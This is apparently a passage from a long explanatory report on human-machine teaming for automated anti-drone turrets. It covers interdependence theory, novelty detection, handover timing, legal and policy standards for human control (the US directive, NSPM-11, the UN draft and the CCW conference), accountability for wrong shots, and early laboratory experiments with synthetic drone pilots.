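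These proposals rest on a theory of *interdependence*, the mutual dependence that makes a group a team. Lawless and colleagues borrow the idea of entropy from physics, where it is, loosely, a measure of how many arrangements are possible. They hold that members of a good team fit together so closely that the team's structure produces little entropy, which leaves more entropy for the work itself. They also borrow the idea of energy states, comparing a perfect team to a system in its ground state, the state of lowest energy, and a quarrelling team to a system in an excited state.

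Information theory can make part of this exact. Suppose two turrets can each cover any of four sectors. If they choose independently and at random, there are 4 × 4 = 16 equally likely arrangements, and the entropy is log₂ 16 = 4 bits. If the second always covers the sector opposite the first, only four arrangements remain, so coordination reduces the entropy to 2 bits. But two turrets stuck in place have an entropy of 0 bits and are useless. Low entropy alone is therefore not enough to identify a good team, and anyone testing the theory would also need an independent measure of how much the team gets done. Lawless and colleagues might reject this calculation, since they consider interdependence to be more than information in this sense.

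The theory suggests two predictions that researchers could test. The first is that an outsider will learn little about who contributes what by watching a well-run team, but a lot by watching a failing one. Researchers could record crews in simulated raids and see whether observers find it harder to separate individual contributions in the better crews. The second is that interdependent people outperform the same people working separately. This is plausible, but ordinary research on teams also predicts it, so confirming it would not support the physics.

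Lawless, in *Toward a Physics of Interdependence for Autonomous Human-Machine Systems*, calls the work "physics-in-progress". He distrusts laboratory studies because their settings are closed and tidy, and he argues that nobody can take a working team apart to see why it works. That makes the theory hard to test, because experimenters usually find causes by changing one part at a time. The practical advice doesn't depend on the physics, and experiments can test whether a warning from the machine helps.

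### Detecting a change

Lawless also doubts that machine learning alone can detect a change of context. In *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026) explain that this is difficult because a trained network fits a curve through its examples, and the curve continues into regions where there were no examples. The network therefore gives an answer there too, often a confident one. Engineers can train several networks and watch for disagreement, or compare a network's predictions with what happens next. Stadelmann and colleagues think these methods help but cannot remove the problem.

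In 2019 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, started SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty), a programme to develop systems that act appropriately in situations nobody prepared them for. It planned to demonstrate them in a military setting (DARPA, 2019). A system first has to recognise that the world has changed and then work out how, according to a statement quoted in TechWell's *Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems for Dynamic Environments* (2019). It then has to respond with little time and few examples to learn from. USC Viterbi's *Want to Teach an AI Novelty* (2020) describes how one team on the programme has an AI learn the board game Monopoly and then changes the rules. This tests novelty detection, but it is easier than a raid because no opponent is trying to make the change look normal.

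Suppose a turret's software predicts where each drone will be one second later, and in ordinary flight 5% of its predictions are off by more than 15 metres. The software tracks drones in groups of ten and raises an alarm if at least five predictions for a group are off by that much in the same second. If these misses are independent, tracking forty drones for 100 seconds will cause a false alarm in about one raid in forty. If the ten drones in one group then do something new that raises their miss rate to 60%, the alarm has an 83% chance of sounding in the first second and a 97% chance within two. An alarm set at four misses would be quicker, but it would sound falsely in about one raid in three.

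The misses may not be independent, however, because a gust of wind moves all the drones together. The test also fails against slow change. If the enemy shifts its route by a few metres each night and the software retrains on each night's data, every raid looks normal. Stadelmann and colleagues call this a "quiet failure" and note that a drift the software does not flag may worry an experienced analyst.

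### Handing over during a raid

Under *adjustable autonomy*, the division of authority between a person and a machine can change while they work, and either may initiate the change. The example of the forty drones from the time budget, now 100 seconds away, illustrates what designers have to decide. As before, the turrets may fire on their own over the river, but a person must approve each shot near housing, which takes 8 seconds. These times and the others below are invented.

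1. *Detection, 68 seconds left.* Ten drones have left the river and are heading for a housing district. The alarm sounds.
2. *Characterisation, 68 to 60 seconds left.* The software compares explanations. Wind would have moved all forty drones, and only ten have turned. A camera shows aircraft where the radar places them, so a radar fault or a false signal is unlikely. The software can't tell whether the ten are malfunctioning or following a new program, and it should say so.
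3. *Response, 60 seconds left.* The turrets go on firing at the thirty drones over the river. They hold fire on the other ten, because the officer's permission does not cover them.
4. *Handover.* The operator needs 12 seconds to understand the new situation, and can then start approving shots.

If the software alerts the operator only when it has finished its analysis, the operator starts approving shots with 48 seconds left and can approve six. If it sends the alert immediately, the operator can assess the situation while the software works, and starts approving with 56 seconds left, enough for seven. This supports the advice to share a change of context early, though the gain is only one drone, while a second operator would add seven. Each false alarm takes up 12 seconds, the time needed for one and a half approvals.

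One operator still leaves three drones without a decision, so someone has to decide beforehand what the turrets do about them. The drones get through if the turrets hold fire, but if the turrets fire when time runs out, the machine makes the final decision on those three even though a person is formally in the loop. The right default depends on what is on the ground below and what the drones carry, so the officer should probably set it for each district. After the raid, a person should also have to restore the original permissions, so that the turrets don't resume firing near housing just because the software has classified conditions as normal.

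The 12 seconds may be easier to shorten than the 8. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), mostly US Army researchers, describe how subordinates restate the mission and the commander's intent in a "confirmation briefing" to reveal misunderstandings before the operation. A turret could similarly display its firing zones on a map and show what it will do at their edges. The interfaces that Madison and colleagues sketch for future command posts are notional.

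### When adding machines helps

A city's many crews and turrets choose their targets separately. In *Designing for Emergent Security in Heterogeneous Human-Machine teams*, Brown (2019) asks whether adding machine decision-makers helps such a group cope better with an attack. In the model, people send each computing job to whichever server is fastest for them, while machines send jobs wherever that most reduces everyone's average delay. An attacker then slows one server.

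Take three servers and three units of work, and let the delay on each server equal its load. Without an attack, each server takes one unit and the average delay is 1. The attacker adds a delay of 1 to the first server. Brown's formulas then give:

| Situation | Average delay |
|---|---|
| People make all the choices | 1.33 |
| Machines place at least 22% of the work, on any server | 1.28 |
| Machines place 67% of the work, but not on the attacked server, and people cannot use the third | 1.33 |
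| The same, with one machine planner that anticipates people's choices | 1.32 |

People avoid the attacked server too much and crowd the other two. The machines accept the slow server, which relieves the others. Brown proves that when everybody can use every server, more machine control never increases the average delay, and enough of it gives the best possible result. The machines don't need to communicate with each other. In the third row, the machines place most of the work but cannot reach the one server where they are useful, so they lose their advantage. The planner in the last row recovers a quarter of that advantage by deliberately crowding the second server, but people's own delay rises from 1.33 to 1.42.

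This is a proof about a model in which simple rules stand in for people. It doesn't carry over directly to guns, which run out of ammunition and can miss, but it suggests that a planner should ask where automated turrets are allowed to fire before asking how many to buy. If crews neglect an unattractive sector and the turrets aren't allowed to fire there, more turrets elsewhere may add little.

### Finding weak points early

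Designers would like to find such constraints before they build anything. Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues developed *interdependence analysis* for this purpose as part of a method called coactive design, which they published in 2014. The designer splits a job into small tasks and lists the abilities each one needs. For each ability, the designer then rates every team member on a colour scale, both as the one doing the task and as a helper. The scale for doing the task runs from "can do it all" through "can do it, but not reliably" and "needs help" to "cannot do it". For the raid, part of the result might look like this:

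| Task | Turret | Operator | What the design needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow forty tracks | Can do it all | Cannot do it | A display of what the turret is following |
| Notice that ten have turned | Can do it, but not reliably | Can help | An alarm, and a way for the operator to raise one too |
| Judge the risk to people below | Cannot do it | Needs help | A map of the district and the drones' predicted paths |

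Each row leads to three kinds of requirements. Team members must be able to see what the others are doing (*observability*), foresee what they will do next (*predictability*) and influence it (*directability*). The method is useful because it identifies where help would make a task more reliable, even if a machine could do the task alone. Johnson's team used it in its winning entry to a 2013 DARPA contest for simulated rescue robots, though the win doesn't show how much the method contributed.

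Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, concentrate on what can go wrong between the person and the machine. Their method has five steps:

1. Draw the person's and the machine's cycles of observing, orienting, deciding and acting side by side.
2. Mark every point where one passes something to the other.
3. Go through a general list of failures at each point. For the machine, the list covers accuracy, bias, variability, stability, uncertainty and robustness. For the person, it asks whether they might use the output in a way the designer did not intend, or stop using it.
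4. Make each failure specific to the system.
5. Trace its causes backwards and its effects forwards through the drawing.

Suppose the turret marks a drone red when its confidence that the drone is hostile is above 50%, and green otherwise. When confidence hovers around 50%, the mark will flicker between the colours. This failure of stability could have opposite effects on the operator, who may learn to ignore the colours or may accept whichever one is showing. A simple remedy is to turn the mark red only above 60% and green only below 40%.

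Larwood and colleagues apply the method to a hypothetical air traffic control system in which an AI recommends a landing order. They have not shown that designers who use the method find more faults than those who don't. A list of known failures will also miss unknown ones, so the method contributes more to robustness than to graceful extensibility.

### Operators as handlers

No analysis will make a neural network fully transparent, but Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, argues that full transparency isn't necessary. (Nathan Gabriel Wood is not the David Woods of the four meanings.) Dogs are opaque too and sometimes disobey, but armies work with them because each handler knows the dog well. Wood proposes that operators of opaque military AI should see themselves as handlers. They would take part in the system's training, try hard to trick it, decide when to use it, and help to repair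 and retrain it after a mission. They would also be responsible for what the system does.

Trying to trick the system is the most practical part of the idea, since an operator who has repeatedly made a turret fail has probably learned something about when it fails. Wood also expects handlers to develop reliable "gut feelings", but this is less certain because a network, unlike a nervous dog, may give no outward sign before it makes a mistake.

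Wood also notes that animals err from fear or frenzy, while software errs because of bad data or enemy interference. Handlers may also become too attached. One American soldier, for example, ran 164 feet (50 metres) under machine-gun fire to retrieve a bomb-disposal robot. Wood suggests bonding the handler with the program and treating the hardware as expendable.

The handler model conflicts with the Australian proposal. If technicians retrain a turret every day or two, the handler's familiarity may be out of date by the next raid. Wood would have handlers take part in the retraining, but this is hard when one update goes to hundreds of turrets overnight. An army could compromise by giving each handler an hour to test the new version and the right to keep the old one. Naming a handler as responsible also does not give that person time to intervene. Wood calls the handler model a sketch and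 reports no test of it.

### Keeping people able to do the job

All these proposals need a person who can still do something useful when the machine fails. Stadelmann and colleagues give the main reason for keeping such people, which is that AI and human experts make different mistakes. Each can therefore catch some of the other's, but only if the person can check the result independently. They also calculate that a system that judges 95% of single images correctly has a 78.5% chance of making at least one mistake in a set of thirty, if the mistakes are independent.

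One of their examples is a rescue team that has to decide under time pressure whether a disfigured person is the missing comrade or bait for an ambush. Software can compare faces, but it cannot take a smell into account without a sensor for it. Their remedy is *co-learning*. Teams and their AI would train together in realistic exercises, so that people learn when the AI is unreliable and engineers can use the recordings to adapt it to that team. The authors expect this to keep people alert, because operators with no real influence get bored and approve everything.

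Stadelmann and colleagues do not directly discuss how skills fade, but their argument implies that people must maintain their skills. A crew that has only watched a turret aim will probably be bad at aiming by hand when an enemy disables the software. In Woods's terms, manual skill is spare capacity that the crew can draw on when the machine reaches its limits.

The paper describes its framework for co-learning in combat as speculative and leaves it to future experiments to find out whether such training works or merely makes people overconfident. It also acknowledges that people sometimes overrule a machine that is right. One proposal is an AI assistant that might "disintegrate" if its team ignores its ethical recommendations too often. This looks like a mistake, because it would punish people for the independent judgement that the rest of the paper is meant to protect.

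Preserving manual skill also takes practice, which would let more drones through if crews did it during real raids. Suppose a crew stops 60% of drones with the turret's software and 30% when aiming by hand. In a raid of forty drones, aiming by hand would let about twelve more through. Crews would therefore have to practise on simulators or against target drones, and commanders would have to make time for this during the war.

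## Legal and policy texts: what human control is said to require

An officer who lets the guns over the river fire by themselves for ten minutes is deciding in advance about drones nobody has seen yet. Some definitions of human control allow this, while others seem to require a person to judge each shot. Diplomats have argued about the wording for more than a decade, and in 2026 both the American rules and a United Nations draft were under revision.

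### Three tests of meaningful human control

Article 36, a British campaign group, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. The group wanted human control over each attack. The people planning an attack would need enough information about the target, its surroundings and the weapon's effects. A person would have to take a positive action to start the attack, and those responsible would be held accountable for the result.

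Whether the officer satisfies a rule about individual attacks depends on what counts as one attack. If each burst is an attack, the officer fails, because nobody started the burst or knew what it was aimed at. If the attack is the whole ten-minute defence of the river, the officer started it deliberately and may well know enough about the airspace. The law of war defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, in offence or in defence, and sets no maximum size. Almost any weapon would satisfy the rule if an attack could last a month, so the rule also needs limits on time and area.

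In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for human control that do not depend on who triggers the system's actions. Under *tracking*, the system must respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. Under *tracing*, its actions must be traceable to at least one person, involved in its design or use, who understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for it.

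Tracking concerns what the turret would do if the facts were different. Suppose a Ukrainian interceptor drone chases a Russian drone over the river. The officer has a good reason to spare the interceptor, but a turret that filters only by size and speed will fire at both. The turret fails the tracking condition even if no interceptor comes that night. Giving interceptors a signal that the turret recognises would improve tracking without adding a person. Adding an operator who approves every shot, including the one at the interceptor, would not improve it. The condition is weak because no machine responds to all of an officer's countless reasons for holding fire, and the theory sets no threshold for how many are enough.

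Whether the tracing condition is met depends on what the officer knows. An officer who has watched the turret fail in trials and knows what lies under its field of fire probably meets it. If technicians retrain the software overnight, as the Australian proposal for rapid adaptation would allow, the officer may no longer understand the turret. The technicians understand the new software but may not know which district the turret is guarding.

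*Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023), by researchers at the Dutch research organisation TNO, proposes designing teams so that people make all the moral decisions, meaning those that affect values such as life, safety and privacy. A machine may still carry out a moral decision that a person made earlier. Deciding beforehand (*prior control*) leaves more time to think, while deciding in the moment (*real-time control*) gives the person better information. The paper recommends making as many decisions as possible beforehand and keeping the ability to adjust at the last minute. The officer's arrangement is close to this, with advance permission over the river and live approval near housing.

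The rule is harder to apply to the turret itself. It gives clear answers mainly for weapons that few people dispute, such as a guided torpedo, which in the Dutch account carries out a decision that people made before launch. A naval mine programmed to explode at a certain acoustic signature relies on a looser description, and an uncrewed boat that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat relies on a looser one still. The turret resembles the mine, because the officer has described a class of objects and the turret determines which objects belong to it. Van Diggelen and colleagues leave the boundary to expert judgement. They also rule out any autonomous behaviour that influences the outcome of a moral decision. Read strictly, this excludes the turret, since a misclassification changes what it shoots.

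Their account is more useful on what people need to make a decision. An operator without enough time or information is in a "moral crumple zone" and takes the blame for a design fault. Someone with 8 seconds for each of forty drones may be in that position, so approving every shot could involve less real control than giving permission beforehand. Doing nothing also counts as a moral decision. In the handover example, three drones reached the housing district before the operator could consider them, so the turrets followed the default for that district. Either the officer, who knew the area, had set that default, or it was still the factory setting, chosen by an engineer who had probably never heard of the district.

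Advance permission can therefore pass all three tests if it is narrow, recent and given by someone who knows the weapon, though none of the tests specifies how narrow or recent it must be.

### What the American directive requires

The Pentagon deliberately left its standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" open. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, notes that the phrase has no agreed definition. In 2016, American diplomats defended the vagueness by arguing that the right level depends on where and how a force uses the weapon. Automatic fire might be appropriate over the river but not over housing. Directive 3000.09 relies on procedure to put the standard into practice.

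Under the U.S. Department of Defense directive, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development. They check that the design allows for human judgement, limits where and how long the weapon operates, and accounts for risks to anything that isn't a target. The weapon needs a second approval before it enters service, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering. At this stage the officials look for evidence from realistic tests against an enemy who reacts, controls that trained operators understand, and software that engineers can reprogram quickly. The deputy secretary of defense can waive both reviews in cases of urgent military need.

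A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that the old approval no longer covers them. This rule would be hard to apply to a turret that technicians retrain every day or two. Officials could grant an approval broad enough to cover a year of updates, but they would be approving those updates before they were written.

An American version of the Kyiv turrets might be exempt from senior review, because the directive makes an exception for supervised local defence against time-critical or saturation attacks. The exception applies even if the weapon stands some distance from the installation it protects. It clearly covers a staffed power station but may not cover a residential district, because the directive doesn't define "installation". Exempt weapons still need testing, a legal review and ordinary approval.

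"Supervised" is also a weaker condition than it may sound, because the operator need only be able to stop the weapon before "unacceptable levels of damage occur". A person cannot stop a half-second burst but may be able to prevent the next one. A separate exception covers supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and uncrewed vessels against objects. The case for this exception is weaker because the weapon may be protecting only equipment.

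The directive excludes cyberspace capabilities. It would require senior review for an American drone that picked out and destroyed an enemy radar by itself, but not for an AI agent that broke into the radar's network and shut it down. The exclusion also covers an agent that defends a network by disabling the computers an intruder is using. The law of war still applies to such operations when they are part of an armed conflict.

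Even officials describe the directive inaccurately. In June 2026 a Defense Department official said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The 2023 text does not contain the phrase "in the loop". *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS before the 2023 revision, had already pointed out that the phrase never appeared in Pentagon policy.

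Outsiders cannot judge how strict the senior review is, because Pentagon officials repeatedly refused to say which weapons had gone through it, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Tan interprets the directive to mean that the United States does not currently authorise offensive, fully autonomous weapons, but adds that the Pentagon has never directly said so. The directive does not ban such weapons, and senior officials could approve one. In October 2026 a congressional watchdog reported that Pentagon AI projects, some of them weapons, did not always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines, according to Eisner's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). That record on related rules gives some reason to doubt that the senior review is strict.

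Human Rights Watch (2023) credited the Pentagon with taking the matter seriously but called the directive "an inadequate response" to the ethical, legal and security risks. The directive is also only internal department policy, which the next administration can change.

### The order to revise it

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required it to review the text every year after that. His order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), directs the armed forces to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI. It also requires "rigorous" testing and AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed, which a person on the loop can do. The order does not mention human judgement over the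 use of force, so the Pentagon could keep, weaken or tighten that standard.

Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, objected a week later in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. He argued mainly on military grounds that if the Pentagon cuts testing, its weapons may kill American troops, allied soldiers or civilians in countries that host American bases. He added that an enemy could deceive a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an accident, so that the host country closes its bases to American forces. Gallego asked whether the Pentagon had studied this danger, whether it briefed allies about autonomous weapons on their territory, and who was working on preventing civilian harm. He requested answers by 26 June, but NOTUS reported that month that he had not yet received a reply.

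The order doesn't cut any tests, so Gallego's objection is to what a rushed revision might do. Michael Horowitz, who was in charge of the previous revision under the Biden administration, told NOTUS that he was less worried because he trusts the armed forces to want reliable weapons. But they have less incentive to prevent harm to foreign civilians than to avoid weapons that fire on their own side. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, said that any policy on this technology might be out of date within six months.

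Others want the revision to settle what the directive's terms mean. Tan imagines a commander who sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks, which scatter for cover before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the swarm may now hunt for individual tanks, since the commander selected a formation that no longer exists. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would go further and treat the whole "kill chain", from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. Under the current definitions, a missile may count as semi-autonomous because a person selected its target, even if that person only accepted what the software proposed.

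Congress could put some of these rules into law. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill would bar the armed forces from letting AI decide whether to use a nuclear weapon, and from planning attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment". It would also require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and to share details of its safety tests. According to NOTUS, the bill does not specify what human judgement would involve, and in June it had not yet reached the Senate floor. The reporting duty may be its most useful part, because Congress would at least learn when a weapon had gone wrong.

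The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. By early December there was no public report of a revised directive, though the Pentagon may have issued one without announcing it. Meanwhile, it was setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to build uncrewed forces quickly, with a target of October 2027 for initial operations. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) lists milestones for new career fields, talks with Congress and the choice of a commander, but none for a new directive.

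The June order also requires that no company be able to disable or restrict an AI system that American forces depend on. This bears on the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, maker of the Claude models. Anthropic had sought assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, and on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The majority in the September ruling accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under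 a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). The case concerns whether a supplier may impose limits on the state and does not settle what the limits on autonomous weapons should be.

### The United Nations draft

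States negotiate over these weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) has been working on a common text. The group's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, contains the wording on which it had reached provisional consensus, but none of it is final until states agree on all of it.

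The draft covers weapons that identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks, even if a person set the target's parameters beforehand or the weapons only damage objects. It would cover the Zaporizhzhia drone and a turret firing by itself over the river.

Its prohibitions mostly apply existing law to autonomous weapons. States may not use those that are inherently indiscriminate, that cause unnecessary suffering, or whose effects they cannot anticipate and limit as the law of war requires. A state may keep a small number of unlawful weapons for training and developing countermeasures, so defenders could practise against prohibited drones.

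"Context-appropriate human judgement and control" comes next. The phrase combines the American word "judgment" with the "control" that many other states want. The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional education, notes that 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in September 2025, while NATO speaks of "appropriate levels of judgment and care". The draft lists measures by which states should put its phrase into practice. Applied to the officer's ten-minute permission, they would work like this:

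- The officer should limit the types of target, the time, the area and the number of shots. The permission sets the first three, so the officer would have to add a maximum number of engagements.
- The turret should not be able to change its mission significantly by itself, for example by learning during the raid and extending its zone to the housing district.
- Somebody should be able to switch the turret off in time, or it should be able to deactivate itself. Because either is enough, a drone without an antenna could comply by self-destructing at a set time, although nobody could recall it.
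- Use should be confined to a defined perimeter and to "military objects". Read literally, this excludes aiming at people, but the draft doesn't define the term.

The draft phrases its prohibitions as binding, but it uses "should" for every measure, which makes the measures advisory. Yet critics fear a permission without limits on time and area.

An earlier version also required effects to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. None of these words appears in the text of December 2025, though some later documents treat the requirement as if it were still there. Other provisions cover part of the same ground, and on several points the American directive is more demanding:

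| Quality | GGE on LAWS draft | U.S. Department of Defense directive |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | Those responsible can "adequately" anticipate the effects | The weapon works as anticipated in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts |
| Reliable | Tests show users what the weapon can and cannot do | Tests establish reliability to a standard that fits the possible harm |
| Traceable | A responsible chain of command, and investigation of incidents | Relevant staff can audit the technology and its data sources |
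| Explainable | Understandable controls, and training | Relevant staff can explain the technology and its data sources |

Losing the word "explainable" probably matters most for neural networks, because they are opaque. A strict duty to explain might have kept such networks out of weapons altogether, which gives some states good reason to resist it. Without that duty, an investigator who asks why a turret fired at an interceptor may learn only how often the turret makes such mistakes.

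### The review conference of November 2026

Diplomats then had to decide whether this draft should become a treaty. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested 15 days in each of two years and a draft protocol by 2028. On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, for the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026), a newsletter from the advocacy group Lex International.

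The vote overstates support for a treaty because an instrument need not be binding. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, published during the conference, gives a lower count. Even that count includes states that are only open to negotiating a binding treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

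The conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Under the CCW's consensus rule, a single state can block a decision, and opposition from powers including the United States and Russia ruled out a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The parties instead gave the expert group two more years to "elaborate" an instrument. They will decide whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework only when drafting ends. If the consensus rule still applies in 2028, the states that blocked the mandate can also block a treaty.

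Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the result a "significant step forward". Beatrice Fihn of Lex International called it "pushing the can down the road", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Both descriptions are fair, because the group now has a deadline and a product to deliver, but the CCW has not adopted a new protocol since 2003.

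### For and against a treaty

Russia argues that existing law already governs autonomous weapons, and the United States prefers voluntary norms. Both positions have serious arguments behind them. The law of war applies to all weapons, including new ones, as the UN draft affirms. It already requires commanders to distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions. A new rule with a broad definition would cover the turrets that protect Kyiv as well as the drones that attack it. If the rule were vague, careful states would give up useful defences while others interpreted it as they liked. Van Diggelen and colleagues, who support meaningful human control, also worry about a badly defined ban. Voluntary standards are also easier to update, and states that would never ratify a treaty might follow them.

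The governments that want a treaty reply that these laws were not written for machines that choose targets. A commander has to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military gain, and existing law does not settle how long before the shot the commander may make that judgement. Ten minutes may be acceptable and ten days too long, but each state decides for itself, usually in secret. States have also agreed on specific rules under the CCW in the past, such as the 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons, which came before the weapons were in wide use.

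Compliance is the hardest problem for supporters of a treaty. A treaty that Russia refused to join would not have bound the people who launched the drones at Zaporizhzhia. It could still affect which components other countries sell and how its members behave. Supporters could also negotiate outside the CCW, as governments did with landmines in 1997. This would probably produce a stronger text but leave out the states whose armies matter most.

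In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposed something narrower than a general ban on autonomous weapons. It would prohibit those whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those designed to attack people. It would permit others under human supervision, within limits on targets, time, area and scale. The ICRC reasons that people cannot obey rules about the effects of an attack if they cannot foresee those effects. The officer's permission over the river fits this scheme well, but automatic fire near housing does not, because the ICRC also suggests confining these weapons to places without civilians. A city trying to stop drones from reaching its homes would find that limit hard to accept. JURIST reported that, after the conference, the ICRC said it regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate for binding rules.

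Many campaigners object to machines killing people even when the machines are accurate. They argue that a weapon that selects a person by sensor data treats a human life as a pattern to match, and that better software would only do this more efficiently. Opponents argue that an accurate machine might kill fewer civilians than a frightened soldier. If so, campaigners would have to explain why dignity outweighs the lives saved. They can reply that states have not shown that such machines would kill fewer civilians, and that the need for speed does little to justify weapons that hunt people. They also fear delay, because a ban is easier to agree on before armies have bought the weapons.

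Most participants in this debate accept some form of human-supervised gun that shoots down drones away from civilians. They disagree much more about offensive weapons, weapons that target people, and whether any rules should be legally binding on states.

### Who answers for a wrong shot

Suppose the turret over the river shoots at a light aircraft and kills the pilot. The operator was watching forty tracks, the officer had approved a class of targets, and the engineers had delivered software that passed its tests. In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that with a sufficiently autonomous weapon it would be unfair to blame the programmer or the commander, and pointless to blame the machine. He concluded that using such weapons would be wrong, because a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death. Later writers call this lack of a responsible person the *accountability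 gap*.

One reply is that the officer chose to take the risk. If the officer knew that light aircraft used the river as a route, approving automatic fire was reckless, and a court or a superior could say so. If the officer had closed the airspace and checked it, the death may be an honest mistake of the kind soldiers also make when aiming by hand. In that case criminal law often punishes nobody, whether or not a machine was involved. The new difficulty arises when a machine does something no person intended that would be a crime if a soldier did it on purpose, such as firing at a marked ambulance.

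Commanders can be guilty of crimes that they should have prevented their subordinates from committing. This doctrine is hard to apply to autonomous weapons, because a turret cannot commit a crime. Tan finds it unclear whether the commander in the scattered tanks example would be responsible if the swarm's actions were unlawful.

The GGE on LAWS draft is based on the principle that states and people cannot transfer responsibility to machines. States must ensure individual accountability through a chain of command and be able to investigate incidents. A state can also owe compensation for a breach of the law when no individual is guilty. In principle, these provisions close much of the accountability gap, but the pilot's family would still have no claim under the law of war after a lawful mistake.

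Another remedy is to name a responsible person beforehand, as in Wood's proposal that operators act as handlers, but this works only if that person has real influence. Van Diggelen and colleagues cite an analysis that counts 24 stages between the political decision to go to war and the execution of an attack, with different people deciding at each. Blaming the operator at the last stage may benefit the people who made decisions at the earlier stages.

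Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argued in 2016 that governments could set a tolerable failure rate for autonomous weapons, as they do for bridges and medicines. Societies accept that a small share of bridges and medicines will fail, and they hold regulators responsible for setting the tolerance and engineers for meeting it. Whoever approved a given rate of wrong shots by autonomous weapons would likewise be responsible for them. The comparison is weaker for people who never agreed to bear the risk, such as enemy civilians. The approach also requires someone to state the rate. The U.S. Department of Defense directive requires developers to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", but it gives no figure.

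## Laboratory experiments: how people cope when a machine fails, errs or is hijacked

Blaming an operator for a wrong shot is fair only if the operator could have noticed the fault and corrected it. Accidents provide some evidence of whether operators can do this, but researchers can't control when accidents happen. In a laboratory, they can make a machine fail at a chosen moment for each of twenty crews and count how many recover.

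### A drone crew with a synthetic pilot

Nancy Cooke, Mustafa Demir, Nathan McNeese, David Grimm and colleagues, many of them at Arizona State University, have done this with a simulated reconnaissance drone. They modelled its ground station on that of the US Air Force's Predator. A crew of three photographs ground targets. The navigator plans the route and passes on the speed and altitude limits for each target, the pilot flies, and the photographer sets the camera and takes the pictures. Each sees only part of the information, and they communicate by typed messages. In most of these experiments the pilot is "synthetic", meaning that a computer does the job or the other two crew members believe it does.

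*The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* (Demir, McNeese and Cooke, 2019) summarises three experiments. In the first, all 20 teams had a human pilot, but the researchers told the other members of ten teams that their pilot was a computer. Those teams liked the pilot more, reported a lower workload and gave the pilot more suggestions. They also planned less and did worse on *target processing efficiency*, a score that starts at 1,000 and loses a point for each second the drone spends at a target and 200 points for a bad or missed photograph. The pilots in both groups were participants picked at random, so the differences probably came from what their teammates believed.

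The second experiment compared three kinds of pilot, with ten teams for each: a computer model of human thinking with limited English, a novice participant, and a member of the research staff who followed a script for asking the right person for the right information at the right time. Teams with the scripted pilot did best. Teams with the computer pilot matched those with a novice on the overall mission score but handled targets less efficiently. The computer could identify what information it needed but not what its teammates needed, so it rarely volunteered any, and its human teammates also came to request information more than they offered it.

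The researchers call this spread of one member's habits through a team *entrainment*. Designers could use this effect by having a machine follow much the same script as the staff pilot did.

### Display failures, pilot failures and a hijack

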